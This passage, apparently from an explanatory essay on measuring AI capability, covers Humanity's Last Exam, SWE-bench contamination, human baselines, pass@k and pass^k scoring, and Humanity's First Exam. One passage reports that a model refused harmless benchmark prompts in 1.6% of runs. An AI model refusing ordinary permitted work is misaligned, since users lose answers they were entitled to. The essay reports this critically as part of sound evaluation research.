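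BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Differences in model size explain some of this. The smallest of these models had half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and the largest had 685 billion. A huge model beats a tiny one at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank the models similarly. Desai and colleagues list their failure to correct for general ability as a limitation. Even so, good scores on a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test are not two independent pieces of evidence for breadth.

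Grading can change a score as much as the choice of questions does. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently. The model scores 90% on average with partial credit, but only 35% (0.9¹⁰) if the report has to meet all ten to count. GDP.pdf, a test about long documents, gives no partial credit, and the highest score in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, was 33%. Graders also make mistakes. When Artificial Analysis made its grading more robust in August 2026, scores rose slightly although the models were the same.

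*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as depending on the model, the benchmark version, the prompts, the computing budget, the judge and the date. The budget alone can change a score greatly. On Artificial Analysis's nine-test index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much.

### Questions that models had already failed

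By 2024 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, so it could no longer distinguish them well. Phan, Gatti and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test, in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI ran the project. The exam began with 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the organizers later removed those that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them from a reserve. The final public set has 2,500.

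Nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, most of them academics, wrote the questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and around 14% of the questions need an image as well as text. All have a short answer that a grader can check.

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how they selected the questions. Each question first went to several leading models. Free-answer questions went forward only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these questions and selected from them. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of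 the next 500.

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the final version of the exam, the best result at the time among models that could attempt every question. The exam's makers say the low scores were partly by design.

An invented example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions. A model always gets 600 of them right, gets 200 right half the time and always gets the other 200 wrong, so its average accuracy is 70%. The organizers give it one try at each question and discard the ones it gets right. That removes the 600 easy questions and about 100 of the uncertain ones. If the model tried the remaining 300 again, it would get about 50 right, or 17%, although its ability hasn't changed.

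A second model with the same 70% accuracy, but with failures unrelated to the first model's, would still score about 70% on those 300 questions. Real models share many weaknesses, so a real second model would score somewhere between the first model's score and 70%. The filtering therefore puts the models used in it at a disadvantage that later models only partly share, and some of the first jump in scores after a release like this comes from that difference. The filtering also distorts comparisons with people, because the organizers picked questions that were hard for models, whether or not people found them hard.

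Filtering is legitimate when the aim is to rank strong models. Artificial Analysis took CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the other 40, which is the better figure for comparing it with other leading models. If it also solved all 30 dropped questions, it would score 84% on the full set, and that would better measure how much of this physics it can do.

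Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 25.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That score isn't strictly comparable with o1's earlier one, because Fable 5.2 had tools, while o1 had none and faced freshly filtered questions. By then, the public questions had also been online for well over a year. The exam's makers list models released after its publication separately because those models' developers had access to the dataset. A private set of questions is meant to detect models that have merely adapted to the public ones.

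Tools probably don't account for most of the rise, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% without them on a refined version of the exam. What the rise means is more debatable. The exam's makers write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a system can do independent research or is an AGI. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* asks which jobs would suit a person who aced the exam. A physics tutor is plausible, but a customer-service agent needs skills that the exam doesn't test. The essay also raises the concern that the prizes encouraged obscure or trick questions.

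### Wrong answer keys

Questions too hard for any model are also hard to check. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and it may not be a gas.

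The exam's makers had experts recheck the answer key and reported disagreement on about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the public exam. The experts who rechecked it may be wrong in some of these cases. But HLE-Verified, an independent revision from 2026, still left 689 of the 2,500 questions marked as uncertain.

Wrong answer keys limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 15% of the keys were wrong, a student who answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and a model that scored 74.2% without matching any wrong keys would have answered 87% of the questions with correct keys correctly. A score well above 85% would be a warning sign, because a model is most likely to reproduce wrong answers if it has seen them.

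The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt without tools and has another language model compare the answer with the key. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. The two tie at 78% on reasoning, but Opus leads by 58% to 50% on knowledge. Chance seldom produces an eight-point gap on 500 questions. So the distinction between reasoning and knowledge is useful for comparing top models, even though Desai and colleagues could hardly tell the two apart across models of all sizes.

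The HLE-Diamond results should not be added to the end of the old series, because the exam is different. Costa examined two other pairs of old and new benchmarks and estimated that detecting even a 10% change in how scores on one version translate into scores on the other would require testing roughly 23 to 31 models on both.

### How a faulty test creates a false weakness

The best-known dispute about test design began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that a tester can make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people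 have to cross in a small boat under rules that forbid some of them from being together unless someone else is present.

Beyond a certain size, accuracy on every puzzle fell to zero. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on how far the models' reasoning could scale.

Within days Alex Lawsen, a researcher who listed Claude Opus as a co-author, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen first objected that the longest solutions would not fit in the models' output. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or some 330,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the models could produce only 64,000. Some models wrote that they would stop because the list was getting too long, and the scoring counted this as a failure to reason. The more damaging objection was that River Crossing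 has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle.

Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged errors in it. The point about River Crossing is still correct, because it is simple mathematics. The point about length explains much less than it seems to, because models were already failing at ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Strict scoring is part of the reason they failed, since a model that gets each move right with 99.9% probability will finish ten disks without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). Thousands of textbooks and web pages contain a program for the puzzle, so writing one shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can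 carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in small steps. The River Crossing weakness was therefore an artefact of the test. The Tower of Hanoi weakness was real for the models of 2025, but it had more to do with carrying out a long, exact procedure than with finding a method.

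A tester can easily catch impossible tasks by running a correct solution through the test before any model takes it. This check can miss a grader that wrongly rejects other correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software, each with the original programmer's fix, which passes the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. In at least 59% of the audited problems, the tests rejected other fixes that worked. Faulty tasks have also turned up in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

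### How contamination creates a false strength

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can inflate the model's score. If a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%.

Measuring contamination in a real model is harder, because outsiders rarely see the training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for it indirectly by asking models which file contained a bug, given only the text of the bug report. A programmer with only the report could only guess from hints in it. The best model named the right file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but the best result on bugs from projects outside the benchmark was 53%.

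Those 23 points are evidence of memory, but they don't measure how much memory raised any model's score for fixing bugs. The projects in SWE-bench are also popular and appear all over the internet, so a model may know their files well without having seen the test itself. In OpenAI's 2026 audit, leading models could reproduce the original fix for some problems, which is more direct evidence of memory. SWE-bench Verified thus understated ability on some problems and overstated it on others, and no simple adjustment to the total score can correct for both.

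Another method is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and see whether scores drop. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on a set of new questions modeled on GSM8K. They add that a benchmark can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it. Developers try many techniques and keep those that raise the score, so over the years their models come to suit that particular test.

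The usual defence is to keep questions private. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to held-out tests in September 2026 to prevent gaming, and since October tests with private questions or answers have made up 60% of its index. But outsiders can't check a private test for doubtful answer keys. FutureHouse could find them in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions and answers were public. Even private questions aren't fully secret, because a tester who queries a company's model over the internet sends them to that company's servers. The office test is easier to protect, because the company running it can use cases that arose after the model's training ended.

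### When the user's work differs from the test

A benchmark that is valid, uncontaminated and correctly graded can still mislead a particular buyer. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this as a mismatch between the mix of tasks in the benchmark and the mix in the buyer's work. The system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the buyer's most frequent tasks are the ones it handles worst.

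For each type of task, the calculation needs only the error rate *e*, the type's share of the benchmark *b* and its share of the user's work *u*. The user's error rate minus the benchmark's equals the sum of (*u* − *b*) × *e* over all types. Here is an invented example for the office model.

| Task type | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing contracts | 1% | one third | 10% |
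| Checking invoices | 5% | one third | 20% |
| Counting stock in photographs | 30% | one third | 70% |
| **Average error rate** | | **12%** | **22.1%** |

The user's error rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.1%. A law firm with the opposite mix, 70% contracts and 10% photographs, would have an error rate of 4.7% with the same model.

The mismatch can also reverse a ranking. A competing model that makes errors on 15% of tasks of every type does worse on the benchmark, where the error rates are 15% and 12%, but the warehouse should buy it because it would make fewer errors on the warehouse's own tasks. The mismatch also changes which improvements are worth paying for. Cutting the photograph errors from 30% to 20% would lower the warehouse's overall error rate by 7 percentage points, while halving the errors on both other types would lower it by about half a point. Gans argues that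 better information about a firm's workflow redirects spending towards this kind of targeted fix, whose value is hard to see from a public benchmark.

Gans proposes that providers publish results by task category, so that each organization can apply its own weights. That helps only if the categories are fine enough. If all the photograph errors come from cluttered shelves, a single score for photographs would needlessly discourage a warehouse with tidy shelves. The mix of tasks also tends to change once people start using a system, because they learn what it does badly and stop asking it to do that. A company can sensibly start by auditing last year's work, but it should repeat the audit once it is using the model.

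### Which people, and under what conditions

Whether a model is "superhuman" depends as much on the people it is compared with as on the model. For example, the published results of Humanity's Last Exam cover only models, and "expert-level" refers to the people who wrote the questions. Suppose a specialist would get 90% in a field that makes up one hundredth of the exam and 2% everywhere else. Their total would be about 3%, while a panel with one such specialist for every field would get 90%. A model that scores 68% would be far above any individual specialist but well below the panel.

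Costa sets out rules for a fair human baseline. Testers should define the participants and their expertise, give them the same tools and time as the model, keep repeated observations and their uncertainty, and document whom they excluded. Breaking any of these rules can reverse the result of the comparison.

**Expertise.** In late 2023, specialists scored 65% on GPQA, a science test made by Rein and colleagues (2023), and the best model scored 39%. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. The comparison with people from other fields is the relevant one for an AGI claim about ordinary adults, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to replace a specialist.

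It is reasonable to let both the model and the person use whatever tools they would have in real work, because tools can change the result. A person multiplying two eight-digit numbers in their head will probably lose to a model that also has no calculator. With a calculator the person wins, and once the model can run one too, they tie. Comparing a model that has a search engine with a doctor who has no textbook isn't relevant to patients, because doctors can look things up in practice.

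The time limit on a task can determine whether AI agents or people score higher. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks in *RE-Bench* (2024). With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people narrowly won, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are long obsolete, so the point at which people overtake agents will have moved.

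**Incentives.** Suppose that participants earn a flat fee for answering questions with four options. Four in five try, and get 95% right. The rest click at random to finish early, and get 25%. The measured human score is 81%, so a model with 88% looks superhuman. If the tester pays a bonus for correct answers and this gets everyone to try, the human score rises to 95%, above the model's. Excluding the random clickers afterwards has the same effect, but exclusion is easy to abuse, since a tester who drops everyone below 90% guarantees a human average of at least 90%.

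**Repeated attempts.** A model that solves 40% of tasks on each independent try will solve 87% if one success in four tries is enough (1 − 0.6⁴). That beats people who solve 75% in one try, but those people would reach 94% with a second independent try. The number of tries allowed should match how the model will be used, and four tries are fair only if the user can easily recognize the right answer.

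The human score also has a margin of error, which reports often leave out. SimpleBench's nine people averaged 83.7%. If their scores typically varied by ten points around that average, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 91%, which includes the best model's 81.9%.

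## Repeating and rewording the same task

The office test gives the model one attempt at each case, in the customer's own words. That is a sensible way to estimate how many cases the model will get right over a year, but it can't show whether the model would handle the same refund request correctly if the customer sent it again or phrased it differently. To find that out, a tester has to repeat and reword the case, then decide how to count the results.

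### At least one success, or all successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task is correct, so it measures best-case performance. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* are correct, so it measures worst-case performance. Both equal ordinary accuracy when *k* is 1, but as *k* increases, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

If a model succeeds with a known probability *p* on each independent run, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. In practice nobody knows *p*. The tester runs the task *n* times, counts *c* correct answers, and estimates

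pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*, and is zero if *k* is larger than *n*.

Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers. All 15 include a correct answer, because only one answer is wrong, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Ordinary accuracy, pass@1, is 83%.

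| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power, which gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, is simpler but overestimates pass^4 on average. If a model's true success rate is five in six, its true pass^4 is 48%. Over many sets of six runs, the shortcut would average 57%, while drawing slips would average the correct 48%. For any single question, however, drawing slips gives a very crude estimate, since the only possible results are 100%, 33%, 7% and 0%. A pass^4 score from six runs is therefore meaningful only as an average over many questions.

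### Families of similar prompts

A prompt family is several versions of one task that differ on the surface and require the same skill. For a family of four, the tester runs each version several times and combines the results:

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@k₁)(1 − pass@k₂)(1 − pass@k₃)(1 − pass@k₄)

family pass^k = pass^k₁ × pass^k₂ × pass^k₃ × pass^k₄

The subscripts stand for the four prompts. With *k* = 4, family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are.

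Suppose a model gets three of the four prompts right in all six runs and the fourth in five, for 23 correct answers out of 24. Its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%. In a benchmark of 136 such families with no other errors, that one wrong answer would lower accuracy by 0.03 percentage points and family pass^4 by 0.49 points, or 16 times as much.

A rewording test also needs repeats of a single wording as a control, because random errors can look like sensitivity to wording. Ana, the cook who spoils one dish in ten at random, would get four orders in a row right only 66% of the time, whether they were worded differently or identically. Wording matters if four wordings, tried once each, fail more often than one wording tried four times.

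### How the prompts of Humanity's First Exam were chosen

Humanity's First Exam repeats and rewords tasks that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes invites the public to contribute more tasks that leading models still get wrong.

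The researchers began with widely shared social-media posts about new models' elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reversing a string of letters or saying which way an arrow points. Then they wrote new prompts, called seeds, for each skill. Reviewers had to agree that a seed was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail it. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four runs. This left 321 seeds.

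Writers next made four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once. Six seeds did not yield enough variants, leaving 315 families.

The variants change more than the wording of a task. One seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. Its variants ask for the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Because the pictures and answers differ too, a family is more like four similar workbook exercises than one question asked in four ways.

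Four people who had not written or reviewed a given seed then tried to solve it with pen and paper. The researchers dropped a family if fewer than three of the four solved its seed, which removed 64 families. They audited the remaining 251 and dropped another 115 because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Close to half of the families that passed the human check had a serious flaw, which is a reason to be wary of any rewording study that skips such an audit.

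Finally, the researchers removed one variant from each family. They dropped a variant the audit had flagged if there was one, and otherwise a redundant one that models passed most often. The finished benchmark has 136 families of four variants, or 544 prompts, and 79 of the families use pictures. They published 28 families and kept 108 private.

### High accuracy and a lower floor

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each answer with the reference. This table shows nine of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested.

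| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
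| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but average only 85.8% on family pass^4. Family pass@4 is at least 98.5% for all 18 models, so it hardly distinguishes them. The family reliability gap, which is the difference between the two family measures, ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

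Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in accuracy and 29.4 points in family pass^4. The second gap is larger mostly because a single failure among 16 answers fails the whole family, and partly because Opus refused to answer in 1.6% of runs. Its family score would be 67.4% if those refusals and a few cut-off answers had counted as correct. The researchers count refusals as failures because none of the prompts gives a reason to refuse, which seems right for a test of reliability.

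The family scores have margins of error of about 4 to 8 points, so the order of the second- to fifth-place models is uncertain. The grading looks sound, because Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

A model can have a low floor because it fails at random or because it fails on the same prompts every time. Averaged over the models, about half of the missing family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra is unusual because its pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it solves nearly every prompt either always or never. Its published scores imply that it got about 11 prompts wrong all six times, and these account for nearly all of its missing family score. Flash-Lite is much more erratic, with a gap of 31 points between the two measures.

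This weakens one of Kelly and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability, because the models solve almost every family at least once. But a model can "solve" a counting family by counting the objects correctly in one of four pictures, on one of 16 tries. That success is poor evidence that it can count the objects in another picture that it gets wrong every time. Six failures in a row don't rule out an occasional success, but on those 11 prompts there is no sign yet that GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability and uses it inconsistently, so asking it again would probably not help.

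### Failures on one prompt but not its siblings

In 61% to 85% of the prompt families where one of the 12 best models fails at all, it fails on only one of the four prompts and solves the other three in every run. A model that simply couldn't count should instead fail all four prompts of a counting family.

Passing one sibling is only weakly linked to passing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has a pass^4 of 93.8% on single prompts. Its family score would be 77.4% (0.938⁴) if failures on the four siblings were unrelated, and 93.8% if siblings always passed or failed together. The actual score is 80.5%, close to the unrelated case. For the top 12 models, the correlation within families ranges from 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that siblings always pass or fail together.

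The filtering may have lowered that correlation. The benchmark excludes families that every model finds easy, and including them would have made prompts in the same family look more alike. Even so, a tester who checks a model on three prompts from a family learns surprisingly little about how it will do on the fourth.

Different models tend to fail the same prompt, so the failures aren't random slips either. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single prompt accounts for at least half of the failures. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, in 78 of 108 runs. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

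Either some detail of that prompt is hard for models, or the prompt has a flaw that the audit missed. The human raters tried only the seeds, so no independent person attempted the variant. Giving it to 20 people would be a cheap way to find out which.

If the failures are genuine, GPT-6.2 Astra's users have no clear category of task to avoid, because the failures occur on individual pictures and wordings. Ben's failures are about as persistent, but they are limited to one dish, which his restaurant could take off the menu.

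### Errors of vision and the effect of more reasoning

Visual perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). Many are near misses, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, which are off by one or have a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, are a recurring cause.

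Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes and was also one of the models under test, which could have biased its labels. Gemini 4 Carbon relabelled the same failures, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%. The two models could share a bias, but the visual share doesn't depend on which of them did the labelling.

About 8% of wrong answers occur because the model gives the standard answer to a famous riddle even though the prompt has changed a crucial detail, or because it accepts a false premise. Smaller models sometimes work out the correct result step by step and then write down a different one.

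These are the family pass^4 scores for four models at low effort and at the highest effort tested. Extra reasoning usually helps more with text and symbols than with pictures.

| Model | Mathematics and procedures, low → highest | Vision, low → highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
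| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

Averaged over the 18 models, extra effort added 28.5 points on prompts with strict constraints, such as an instruction to avoid a certain word, and 1.9 points on counting objects. Sonnet is a clear exception, with a gain of 20 points on vision. Hydrogen lost 14 points on vision, but with only 51 vision families, its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The safest reading is that extra effort reliably fixes procedural slips and has an unpredictable effect on vision tasks.

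Some reasoning is usually much better than none. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on family pass^4 with no written reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. But Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest. The most expensive setting may not be the most reliable, so a buyer should test both low and highest effort on the intended work.

### Why the scores are not everyday error rates

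GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 2.2% of runs, but that isn't its everyday error rate, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had failed. If only one everyday question in 20 resembled these prompts and the model never failed the others, its everyday error rate would be about 0.1%. Nobody has measured the real proportion, which could be far higher for a warehouse that counts stock in photographs all day.

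Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, and that these models do about as well on variants as on seeds. The release dates mean that nobody could have written the prompts around those models' particular mistakes, but the prompts still aren't a sample of ordinary questions. The selection also wasn't entirely blind to the new models, since some of their answers informed the later audit and the choice of which variant to drop.

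A high score on this benchmark is therefore easier to interpret than a low one. A model that gets all 16 answers right in 92% of families has done so on questions that writers chose to make models fail. A score of 50% shows that a model has blind spots, but not how often a given user will run into them.

### Whether people would do better

The study's family pass^4 results don't show how far models fall short of people, because the study has no human score on the same measure. Each rater tried a seed once and never saw its variants.

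On the 136 final seeds, the raters gave 494 correct answers out of 544, or 90.8%. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). That rate is lower than that of every model in the benchmark except Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The assumption understates the human score, because someone who solves a puzzle once will usually solve it again. If a person always got the same result on the same prompt, but errors on the seed and its variants were unrelated, the human score would be 0.908⁴, or 68%. If solving the seed guaranteed solving all the variants, the score would be 90.8%. That is about the maximum, since nobody can get all 16 answers right without getting the seed right.

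So the human score could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 91%, and 16 of the 18 models fall inside that range. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%, is above it, but by less than the margin of error. A fair comparison would need people to answer all four prompts of a family several times, preferably over several days so that they don't answer from memory.

The human score of 90.8% is also inflated, because the researchers dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four raters solved. On all 315 seeds, the raters scored 80.3%. Some of the dropped seeds were probably bad questions, but selecting seeds this way also raises the score by chance. If every rater had an 85% chance of solving each seed, keeping only those with at least three correct answers would raise the score to about 90%. New raters would still average 85% on the seeds that were kept.

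Kelly and colleagues address the worry that people also find the questions hard by looking only at the 86 families whose seed all four raters solved. The reliability gap barely changes, at 7.0 to 80.6 points, and 13 of the 18 models do worse on these families than on the other 50. This is good evidence that models aren't failing merely because the questions confuse everybody. It doesn't provide a human floor, because four first attempts by four different people are a weak test of consistency. If each rater had an 85% chance of solving any given seed, all four would solve about half of the seeds by luck.

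The study shows convincingly that people and models find different things hard. Across all the candidate seeds, people were least accurate on mathematics and procedures (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the final seeds, models scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of difficulty can be compared. Across 19 narrower skills, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64).

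The human raters' mistakes look familiar. When one question referred to an invented event, three of its four raters answered with the name of a real treaty. On another, which asked for the capital letters in a sentence, three of four added or left out a letter. People make mistakes when a task is tedious, but few would expect a program that doesn't get bored to have trouble counting keys.

### Rewording harder problems

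Earlier rewording studies mostly used mathematics. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, who wrote the problem about Oliver's kiwis, turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each with new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the set. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as the one about small kiwis, cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

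The results with irrelevant remarks are the stronger evidence. Scores also varied from one version of the set to another, but much of that variation would occur by chance. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 13 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems, even if the names and numbers made no difference. A lower average on the new versions is harder to dismiss as chance, though it could mean that models had memorized some of the originals or that the new numbers were harder to work with. GSM-Symbolic is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are long obsolete.

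Changing names and numbers also leaves the method of solution unchanged, so it tests only a mild kind of robustness. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, 2025) used all 1,051 problems set from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam, a very hard American university competition, and added five transformed versions of each. The transformations test different guesses about why a model fails. Hao concluded that surface changes were no longer the main problem for the strongest models, which struggled most with carrying a plan for a proof over into a changed setting.

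*FormInv* (2026) found that more accurate models are also more consistent only on easier material, so accuracy can't replace a separate test of consistency. Its nine models scored between 86% and 96% on a hand-picked set of theorems, and the more accurate ones were more consistent when the wording changed (a correlation of −0.965 between accuracy and inconsistency). This is partly because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the relationship no longer held. The two most consistent models on the harder set were both reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, but they led the next model by only about two points. Both are old now, so the warning about relying on accuracy is more useful than the ranking.

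Users reword their requests and also make typing errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brittlebench* that clean, fixed questions can therefore overstate performance, and propose a framework for measuring how sensitive models are to such noise. An office test that uses customers' original messages already includes some of this noise.

ObviousBench, a project from 2026, returns to elementary text tasks such as counting characters, changing spellings, putting things in order and handling negation. Its draft website has no scores yet, but its scoring method is useful because a program marks whether the answer is correct separately from whether the model followed the required format. If a model adds an explanation when asked how many words a sentence has, a person won't mind, but software that expects only a number may crash. A single pass mark would treat a correct answer with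 an added explanation and a wrong count as the same kind of failure, although the formatting error is usually much easier to fix.

Writing good variants by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have models do it. JaggedBench (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automatically searches for weaknesses to measure whether a model's reasoning holds up when a problem is changed. Kelly and colleagues group it with studies that mostly alter problems at the edge of models' ability, such as competition mathematics, whereas their own benchmark alters easy ones.

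*Automatic Robustness Stress Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes one such search. One model rewrites a mathematical problem without changing its meaning, and the model under test answers it. Another model checks whether the meaning is intact and whether the answer is wrong. If the answer is correct, the rewriter uses the earlier results to guide its next attempt, up to a fixed number of attempts.

A search like this finds rare failures efficiently, but the failure rate it reports depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails any given version 2% of the time, independently, one attempt finds a failure in 2% of problems and 50 attempts find one in 64%. Mistakes by the checker accumulate in the same way. If 1% of versions change the correct answer and the checker misses it, 50 attempts would produce a false failure in up to 39% of problems. Testers who report results from an automatic search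 should therefore give the number of attempts and have people check the failures it finds.

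## Testing agents on long tasks

Counting the keys in a picture takes a single answer, but most office work takes many steps that depend on each other. An AI agent does such work by running a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model sees the result before picking the next action. If the agent miscopies a figure from an invoice at step 5 of 100, every total that depends on that figure will be wrong, even if the agent makes no other mistakes.

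### How small errors add up

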